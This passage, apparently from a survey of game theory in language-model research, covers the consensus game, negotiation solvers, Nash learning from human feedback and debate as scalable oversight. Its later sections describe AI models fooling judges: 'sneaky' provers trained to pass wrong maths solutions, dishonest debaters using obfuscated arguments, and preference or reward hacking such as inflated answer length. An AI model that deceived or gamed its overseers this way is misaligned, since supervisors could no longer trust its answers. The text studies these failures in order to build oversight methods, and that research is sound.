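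Chen and colleagues object to the consensus game's payoff. If the generator produces a wrong answer when told to produce a correct one, a discriminator that recognises the mistake earns more by approving the answer. Their alternative uses several different models as judges and rewards each judge for reports that carry information about the other judges' reports.

Suppose two judges assess eight answers, divided into two groups of four. For each group, a two-by-two table counts how often each pair of verdicts occurred. If the judges agree that two answers in each group are correct and two are incorrect, each table has 2s on one diagonal and 0s on the other, so its determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. The reward is the product of the two determinants, 4 × 4 = 16. A judge who calls every answer correct gets no reward, because each table then has a row or column of zeros and a determinant of zero.

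The reverse code is still possible, however. A judge who always reports the opposite of what it thinks turns each determinant into −4, and the product is 16 again. Chen and colleagues' proof allows for this exception by assuming that judges start near an honest policy and make only small changes, so the starting point matters here too.

Researchers have also used game theory to explain decoding methods that were already common. *Decoding Game on Minimax Optimality of Heuristic Text Generation* (2025), a conference paper, treats text generation as a game between the program that writes the text and an adversarial "Nature". According to the paper's summary, the usual practice of discarding improbable words and rescaling the probabilities of the rest is close to the best strategy in that game.

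### Solvers for whole conversations

Google DeepMind's researchers used equilibrium for a different purpose, to make a language model a better negotiator. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation between two models as a game that the team's existing software can solve. Marc Lanctot, who had led the work on PSRO, was a co-author.

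A speaker has too many possible sentences for any solver to list. Gemp and colleagues therefore let the solver choose an instruction for the next message, such as "use an assertive tone", from a short list. The language model writes a message that follows it. Cicero's planner had worked with its language model in a similar way, except that it passed on planned orders, not a tone. The rest of the game follows:

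- Each player knows the messages so far, its own private information and the instructions it has followed.
- The model's choice of words counts as chance, since the same instruction can produce different messages.
- The game ends after a fixed number of messages, or when a language model decides that the conversation is over.
- Another language model reads the conversation and works out each player's payoff.

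The researchers built three kinds of game. In the first, two people with private preferences about the day arrange a meeting, and the instruction specifies which day to propose. In the second, two people trade fruit that each values differently, and the instruction sets the tone. The third is a debate on a set topic, where the choice is whether to appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, wrote the messages and scored the results.

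The team first checked that the parts worked. In the debates, a separate model correctly identified the requested style from the message in 75 per cent of cases. For the meetings and trades, the researchers filled in templates whose correct payoffs they could calculate, and the larger version of PaLM 2 often came within a few per cent of those payoffs.

They then ran counterfactual regret minimisation, the method from poker, on 200 generated games of each kind. They measured how much a player gained by switching to the solver's advice when neither had been using it, and how much the players could gain by abandoning the advice when both were following it.

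| Game | Gain from adopting the advice | Gain from abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit trading | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Adopting the advice was worth about four times as much as abandoning it in each game. Following it is close to an equilibrium, but only in the game limited to the listed instructions. A person could still do better with an argument outside the list. The meeting and trading games are also mixed-motive. For such games the method guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, which doesn't protect a player who follows the advice against a partner who doesn't.

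The team used PSRO to go beyond a fixed list of instructions. In a fruit-trading game, the starting instructions were calm, assertive, submissive and "any". The first equilibrium favoured submissive, perhaps because it led the other model to act as if it were responsible for a fair result. The program then tried random new instructions against that equilibrium, kept the most profitable one and solved the game again. Repeating this process added angry, then relaxed, then enthusiastic.

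Solving every new conversation as a game takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a small network to predict the solver's output from the text so far. To test it, they modeled two people each choosing which model should negotiate for them. At equilibrium, these people chose the model with the network over the same model without it about 76% of the time for fruit trading but only about 44% for scheduling meetings, so the network did not help with meetings. Gemp and colleagues suspect that the numerical summaries of the text captured its tone but little about the best day to meet.

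Models have become much stronger since PaLM 2, and some may no longer need a solver to play well. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games, tested ten models against the exact equilibrium strategy in 27 games that a computer can solve. One model did as well as the equilibrium strategy, as far as the researchers could measure, but no model mixed its choices in the equilibrium proportions.

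The two findings are compatible, because a player who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium player and loses only to an opponent who notices the pattern. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested for this weakness in a version of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, where one player should choose each side half the time. With reasoning switched on, six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 11 of 12 tests. With a tool that produces random choices, Claude Haiku 5.5 played so close to equilibrium that the tests detected no difference, but three of the other models still failed every test. A solver that sets the probabilities and a program that draws from them would still help these models.

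Better bargaining is mainly an improvement in capability. Gemp and colleagues say that strategic agents could exploit others, or leave a whole group worse off even when nobody means harm. They hope that solvers can also look for equilibria with high total welfare. In the debate game, the solver chose a style of persuasion and a language model did the scoring, on topics such as whether dogs make better companions than cats. Another difficulty is that a higher score in this game means a more convincing message, and has no clear connection with whether the message is true.

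### Agreement and truth

The consensus game is more plausibly about truth, since its players try to sort correct answers from incorrect ones. But the only information it uses is the model's own probabilities. In the earlier example, if the model, as a judge, had given 0.9 to Chicago and 0.3 to Honolulu, the same update would put the generator at 93% for Chicago. The two players would agree on the wrong answer, since Obama was born in Honolulu. Zhang and colleagues use "specious" for wrong answers that both the generator and the verifier accept.

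Agreement between the two methods is useful evidence only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose a model picks the right option out of four 60% of the time with either method, and the two methods' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both methods are then right on 36% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 5%, so when they agree, they are right about 87% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are right only 60% of the time.

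LLaMA's two views disagreed on most questions, so the game had plenty of room to improve its answers. A better model's views probably conflict less often, and its remaining errors are more likely to appear in both. This may be why equilibrium ranking added so little in Chen and colleagues' tests, although nobody seems to have measured this.

TruthfulQA is the closest to a direct test. It has over 800 questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions, which a language model may have picked up from its training text. With the 13-billion LLaMA, picking the most probable word each time scored 33.1%, the initial discriminator scored 39.1%, and the best form of equilibrium ranking scored 39.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The model does seem to reject some misconceptions when judging answers that it repeats when generating them, but the game added less than a point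 to the initial discriminator's score. The scoring is also crude, since it checks whether an answer's wording is closer to a list of true answers or to a list of false ones.

Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. Chen and colleagues call a judge truthful if it reports what it thinks, even if that is false. Their proof also assumes that the judges' opinions are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the models run separately. But models trained on much the same text may well share a false belief, and the payment would reward them for agreeing on it.

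*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) treats each word position in an answer as a player whose payoff is the probability of its word given all the others. The program repeatedly replaces the word at the position where a change would raise the payoff most. In one example, a small model first wrote that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and the game changed "Barcelona" to "Madrid", which made the whole sentence 1.26 times as probable. Jafari and colleagues add that the improvement in accuracy was a coincidence, because a more probable text isn't necessarily correct. On three sets of questions, small models using the method scored higher than ordinary models up to 18 times their size, though every model was told how long the right answer was.

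When a supervisor knows less than the model, the disagreement between the model's two views may be more useful to her than the equilibrium. It shows her which questions to check, but equilibrium ranking replaces it with a single answer, often a confident one.

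## Training on human preferences as a game, from 2023

Equilibrium ranking changes how a finished language model picks an answer. From 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Research and Microsoft applied similar mathematics to an earlier stage, the training that teaches a model to give answers people like. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version.

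### One score per answer

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the chance that people prefer y to another answer y′ is

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

An answer that scores 0.85 higher than another should win 70% of comparisons between them. An answer wins more than half the time only if its score is higher.

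Suppose people compare three answers, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, and C beats A 60%. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three people and three answers. The first person ranks the answers 3, 1, 2, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1.

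A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still gives each answer a score, but the score depends on which answers happened to be in the training data. Munos and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the scores rank answers by their average win rate against the answers in the training set. If A, B and C are equally common in that set, B scores highest, with a win rate of 53%, so a model that maximises the score always answers B, even though people prefer A to B 60% of the time. If developers then collect new data in which 80% of the answers are B, A scores highest. If 80% are A, C scores highest, and if 80% are C, B does. Retraining on the model's latest answers could therefore move it from B to A to C and back to B indefinitely.

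### The preference game

The alternative is to treat the choice of answer as a game. Two players each submit an answer, and a player's payoff is the chance that people prefer her answer to the other one. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game works like a zero-sum game, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

In the example, the equilibrium gives answer A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. As a check, the table shows how often each answer wins against that mix.

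| Answer | Against A (50% of the mix) | Against B (25%) | Against C (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

No single answer does better than break even, so no mixture of them can either. The weights depend on the margins. A gets the most weight because B against C is the most lopsided comparison, just as a rock-paper-scissors player would play rock more often if scissors beat paper by a larger margin.

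### Google DeepMind's version

Rémi Munos had also worked on the 2020 paper about self-play that goes in circles, and his group's solution resembles the one behind DeepNash. Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers together as input and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then add DeepNash's penalty for departing from a reference policy, with λ in place of η. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this training and stays fixed. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues justify the penalty partly on safety grounds, since developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe.

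Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps. It first blends the current policy with the reference:

mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηλ) × π_ref(y)^(ηλ)

It then raises the probability of answers that do well against the blend:

new π(y) ∝ mix(y) × exp(η × chance that y beats an answer drawn from the mix)

The step size η shrinks over time. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C equally often and λ is 0.1. B does best against an even mix, so the first update moves the policy to 32% A, 45% B and 23% C. As B becomes more common, A gains because it beats B. The policy settles at about 39% A, 37% B and 24% C. With λ at 0.01, it settles at about 50%, 27% and 23%, close to the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

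Munos and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the divergence of the equilibrium from the current policy is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). As with DeepNash, the bound holds for the latest policy, so there is no need to store and average many versions of a large language model.

The proof covers policies that fit in a table, with a separate probability for each answer. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so the practical version approximates:

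1. The current model writes one answer to a prompt, and an opponent writes another. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference, and β is the reference's share.
2. The blend would need a sum over every possible text, so the program blends the two models' probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This gives a slightly different opponent.
3. The preference model compares the two answers. Training makes the first answer more likely if its chance of winning, minus one half and the penalty, is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

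The program takes one small step of this kind before the opponent changes, instead of solving each round fully as the theory requires.

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, then trained a smaller model to write summaries. They used PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match-up.

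| Reference's share of the opponent (β) | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The best of several settings beat RLHF about 60% of the time, while neighbouring settings scored much closer to 50%. The results rise and fall by more than the sampling error of about two points, so some of the difference probably comes from chance in training. Munos and colleagues say they wanted to show that the method can work in practice, not that it is better, and point out that the two approaches used different learned models of people's preferences.

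### One player instead of two

A month later, Google Research published a related method in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls the equilibrium the minimax winner, a term from voting theory. The researchers wanted to avoid training two networks against each other, which is often unstable and takes twice the memory.

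Their main result is that one network is enough. Suppose two copies of a learner start out identical and use the same low-regret rule in a zero-sum game. Because each plays against a copy of itself, both get the same feedback and make the same change. They stay identical, so there is no need to store the second. The average policy over the run approaches the equilibrium.

Their method, SPO, samples several attempts from the current policy, has a rater or preference model compare them, and uses each attempt's win rate as its reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy on these rewards. When one option is clearly best, SPO finds it faster than the general guarantee implies.

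The experiments used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. When the combined preferences of three groups of raters formed a cycle, SPO reached the equilibrium almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model usually settled on a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a plane, and each finishing point lost to points a little further round a circle. Because no point was best, the robot learned to sweep around a circle of radius 10. SPO also learned at least as fast as the reward-model method on many ordinary tasks without cycles. But when the researchers flipped some of the raters' verdicts at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out mistakes. Human raters make many mistakes, so this is a concern for using SPO on chatbots.

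### Direct Nash Optimization

Microsoft Research brought the idea to a general chat model. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same update as Swamy and colleagues and proves that its algorithm approaches the equilibrium on average. Each round also produces a policy that people prefer to the previous one, if the training step is accurate enough.

The version they ran is simpler:

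1. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model from OpenAI, writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo scores all six on a six-point scale.
3. The program keeps pairs in which the better answer scored at least 5 and the worse one at least 2 points less. The gap can be 1 point if the better answer came from the model in training.
4. Training raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, and the new model goes back to step 1.

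Step 4 is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Rosset and colleagues accept that their procedure looks like DPO in a loop, but say that a carefully designed loop can approach the equilibrium. Step 2 weakens that claim because it gives the six answers to a prompt one score each, and scores always rank the answers in order, so the preferences among them can't form a cycle. Rosset and colleagues reply that GPT-4 Turbo sees all the answers side by side, which brings its scores as close to a general preference as they could get. The scores still rely on the assumption that one number per answer can capture preferences, which the theory was meant to remove.

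They measured the result with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judged answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's. The benchmark can adjust the win rate for length because such judges tend to favour long answers.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 1,174 |
| Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset | 19.5% | 1,884 |
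| Direct Nash Optimization, three rounds, same prompts | 22.6% | 2,228 |
| Direct Nash Optimization, six rounds, ten times the prompts | 33.1% | 2,683 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is the unadjusted figure. On the same prompts, the gain over ordinary DPO was three points, and much of the rest came with more data and more rounds. By the third round, the model's own answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of the new training pairs. Over the three rounds, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, while scores on a test of common misconceptions rose from 48.9% to 60.6%.

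Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt the method and ran it on two other models, using GPT-4o as teacher and judge. Three rounds raised the adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The small Llama model scored above the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 41.4%. When a larger open model from the same family was the judge, the gain was 62% as large for Llama and 82% as large for Mistral.

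So the recipe transfers, though Tsai and colleagues are careful about why. They trained each configuration only once, GPT-4o judged work that its own answers had helped shape, and the practical method "does not inherit these guarantees" from the theory. Removing the teacher's answers from the training pairs was among the changes that lowered the Llama model's score by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from imitating a stronger model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a follow-up to DeepMind's paper, addresses part of the gap between theory and practice. It proves that a simple form of self-play converges for policies with adjustable parameters, identifies a possible stability problem, and proposes a more stable version.

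### How common are the cycles?

The case for these methods over RLHF is strongest if people's preferences form cycles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that assuming they don't is a decisive disadvantage of most theoretical work, but it argues only that cycles could occur.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) calculates how often to expect preference cycles. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixes of individual rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 under the paper's assumptions about how people rank things. A chatbot has an enormous number of possible answers, so by this reasoning there are cycles among them. The cycles may involve answers the model would never give, or preferences so close to a tie that ignoring the cycles does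 little harm.

Two papers found cycles in data other than human ratings of chatbots. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) used measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on which language model was better, and found a cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices can also form cycles when the models are forced to pick between two items. It explains these choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with the model drawing on a different one each time. Such cycles matter for Direct Nash Optimization and similar methods, where a language model is the rater.

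DeepMind's summarisation experiment gives some indirect evidence on how common cycles are in human preferences. The preference model, which could represent cycles, agreed with human verdicts about 78% of the time, and the reward model, which couldn't, agreed about 76% of the time. If cycles were a large part of those preferences, the gap should have been wider. However, the test used only comparisons that raters were confident about, and cycles are more likely among close calls.

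None of this shows whether any company trains its released chatbots this way. The experiments used simulated robots and fairly small models.

### What the guarantee leaves out

An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, as judged by the raters or the model that stands in for them. This improves on a reward model that always answers B and loses to A. The equilibrium also avoids some arbitrary choices. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, three almost equally large groups have conflicting preferences that form a cycle. A slight increase in one group's size can change which answer scores best, but it barely changes the equilibrium probabilities. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of people, the equilibrium gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

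The DeepMind and Google Research papers both present this as a way to respect diverse preferences, but I think it does so only when there are cycles or exact ties.

With two answers and a 51–49 split, there is no cycle, and the equilibrium gives the majority's answer every time, as training against a reward model would. The penalty for leaving the reference policy makes both results less extreme. Even a mixed equilibrium only randomizes among answers, without matching them to the person asking.

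The larger gap is that the raters are not players in this game. Their judgements set the payoffs, and the theory treats those judgements as given. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one because they can't check the facts. Without a penalty, the equilibrium is to give the wrong answer every time. The preference model in DeepMind's method would learn the raters' preference accurately, and better optimisation would only make the language model give the wrong answer more consistently.

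Manipulation is a harder case, since a model can learn what sways raters. Munos and colleagues suggest that training directly on preferences could avoid reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In their own results, however, the version trained only against the fixed reference model beat it 94% of the time, as judged by PaLM 2, while versions trained against other opponents beat it 96% to 99% of the time. They suspect the first version was "preference hacking", or exploiting quirks it had learned in the preference model. Training against a changing opponent seems to help, but it can't remove a weakness that every opponent can exploit equally.

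Length is the clearest example of such a weakness. In Rosset and colleagues' main experiment, the average answer grew from 162 words to 671 after one round, then fell to 361. They describe the jump as computation wasted on a spurious signal. Tsai and colleagues saw Mistral's answers grow from 1,375 characters to 7,506. They also cite a test in which a program that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt reached an adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Such a policy would do very well in a preference game with the same judge.

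On this evidence, these are mainly better fine-tuning methods. They would count as progress on alignment where raters know what they want and the difficulty is combining their views, the problem voting theorists developed the minimax winner to solve. They don't help a supervisor who can't tell which answer is right. Debate also has two models compete before a judge, but it lets each model point out the other's mistakes, which the preference game doesn't.

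## Debate between models as a method of oversight, from 2023

Training a model on people's preferences works only as well as people can judge its answers. Debate is meant for questions that they can't judge unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while they were at OpenAI. Two models see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train the models by self-play.

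Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of the passport, because Alice has a reason to bring it up. If she switched to Hawaii instead, she would be admitting that Bali is better than Alaska, and she should lose. A debate therefore follows only one line of argument.

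The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium.

A short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She has to divide them between the two halves, and claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half, which really has two. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob picks the second range. After two more splits, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has only had to add small numbers and check whether 15 is prime. Settling the same dispute about the primes below a billion would take about 30 splits. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited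 computing power can, by watching ideal debaters, settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. A judge who only checks a single model's answer can settle problems in the class NP, which most theorists think is much smaller.

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one named in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% if the second debater didn't have to name a digit and could win with any mistake by the judge. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's value, and they chose pixels by search rather than being trained to choose them.

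### Doubly-efficient debate

Irving later moved to DeepMind, where he returned to the theory of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. Piliouras, an algorithmic game theorist, had co-written the 2020 paper on cycles in self-play. Debate was close to what he already studied because it combines a two-player zero-sum game with questions about how much the players can compute.

The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know how many primes each range contains. If the numbers have hundreds of digits, he can't, and a liar could win by forcing him into a calculation that nobody can finish. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules that keep honesty affordable. Suppose somebody could settle a question by following T steps, some of which call for human judgement,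 such as whether a medical study has a serious flaw. Their main result divides the work as follows:

- The honest debater does about T log T work, little more than it takes to follow the steps.
- The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power and still loses.
- The judge checks one disputed step, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out all the steps, the other, Bob, names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the steps make up a long legal contract, a human judge reads only a few sentences of it. The debaters can also question copies of each other that haven't seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for either debater to adjust its story along the way.

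People often disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a model reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If the other model objects, raters look at that study, and the first model wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

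This version requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by at most K points. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The theorem is about this growth, but even with K equal to 1, the published formula gives around 20 million judgements on the disputed step, too many for anyone to use the procedure.

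There is another cost. Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that people could have checked with enough time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Recursive debate, as in the prime example, avoids this problem because the debaters expand only the part in dispute. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit it, a problem that had already appeared in debate experiments. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Fast tests show both debaters that she is wrong, but they don't reveal the factors. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob would have to factor x to know which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

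Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
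4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward at the start if her answer fits Bob's estimate. At each later stage, she earns more if she correctly predicted the direction of his error and loses if she got it wrong. The rewards get larger towards the end, so that Bob loses more when Alice exposes a lie than he gained from it earlier.

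In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which agrees with his view that x isn't prime. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for one of them, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting the other way also averages zero. Alice can't find the flaw either, so her trick no longer works.

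The rules make debate harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that she can find a stable argument, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning a random quarter of those studies is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a 10% doubt about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

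Without stability, Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may lose too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They expect stability to be common in science and law, where conclusions depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence, and suggest checking mathematical proofs with software instead.

The method is less practical than the word "efficient" suggests. Developers would need to run roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. Bob's computation also includes a factor of 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. So the method saves the most when an argument has many more subclaims than ρ, but that is also when Bob needs the most computation.

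The main theorem of the original 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. That month, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) took a different approach, with protocols that use a single prover for computations that consult human judgement.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested at Google DeepMind whether debate helps a real judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets, including maths, logic and reading comprehension, and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged, ranging from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The study used about 5 million model calls.

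Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate on every set of questions, but the researchers point out that a consultant that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. Debate had less of an advantage over a judge working alone. It helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, though not as much as showing the judge the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less able, debate helped a little or not at all.

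The results were more favourable to debate when a model could choose its own side. Judges believed a consultant just as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much better at rejecting a wrong one. Training with consultancy could therefore reinforce a model's mistakes more than training with debate would. Stronger debaters also made judges modestly more accurate.

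None of the debaters had been trained to debate, and in theory debate leads to accurate supervision only after such training has converged. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging arguments.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI did train its models for a game. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, report a project by a group there called Superalignment Games. A model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, solved school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was. Each round of training had two stages:

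1. The verifier learned to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using a mixture written by the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover received a role at random. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earned them for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

DeepMind's PSRO also trains against a mixture of earlier players.

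Rewarding a prover only for correct answers made it the most accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check. Training against the verifier kept the solutions readable but gave up some of that accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small model had judged them in training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. Because the same training produces both a model that explains itself well and one that is good at fooling people, a developer has to be sure which one it is using.

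The method needs problems with known answers to decide which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues describe this as the easier case and leave the harder case of problems without known answers, which is the main reason for wanting oversight, to later work.

### Newer tests

Studies since 2025 have looked more closely at the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. With debate, they were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models imitating people with such beliefs. The models' higher accuracy might suggest that they are good substitutes for human judges.

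*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that weak models can stand in for human judges. It covers five experiments with 507 people and over 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to understand. Debate made people more accurate, while its effect on the weaker models ranged from a significant improvement to a decline, depending on the setting. A model can start out more accurate than people and still learn less from a debate. If the study's result holds up, experiments like DeepMind's, which used weak models in place of people, may have underestimated how much debate helps human judges.

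The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie has some support too, from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). But the paper found that models sometimes wrote more elaborate and better arguments for the side they didn't believe, so a judge who rewards polish could pick the wrong debater.

Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when a weaker model supplies the rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained through debate are less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge. It leaves to future work the tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, where better supervision would be most valuable.

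### Public money for game theory

Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and started there in April 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. He became its chief scientist. The institute's alignment team planned to find gaps in promising safety methods and turn them into problems that specialists in existing fields could solve.

The institute's main way of reaching those specialists is the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 that offers grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Shafi Goldwasser as one of its advisers. Her research on delegating computation inspired the "doubly-efficient" part of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work.

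In *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), the Alignment Project fund asks for incentives and mechanisms that lead strategic AI agents to good equilibria. It also wants to know whether a safety proposal still works under a different definition of equilibrium, or when the agents become more capable. Many questions in its other research areas concern debate. The fund's first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects across all its research areas, not only game theory.

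In 2026 Irving left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that lists game theory among the fields it wants to combine. Its founders write that a method like debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

### If training stops short of equilibrium

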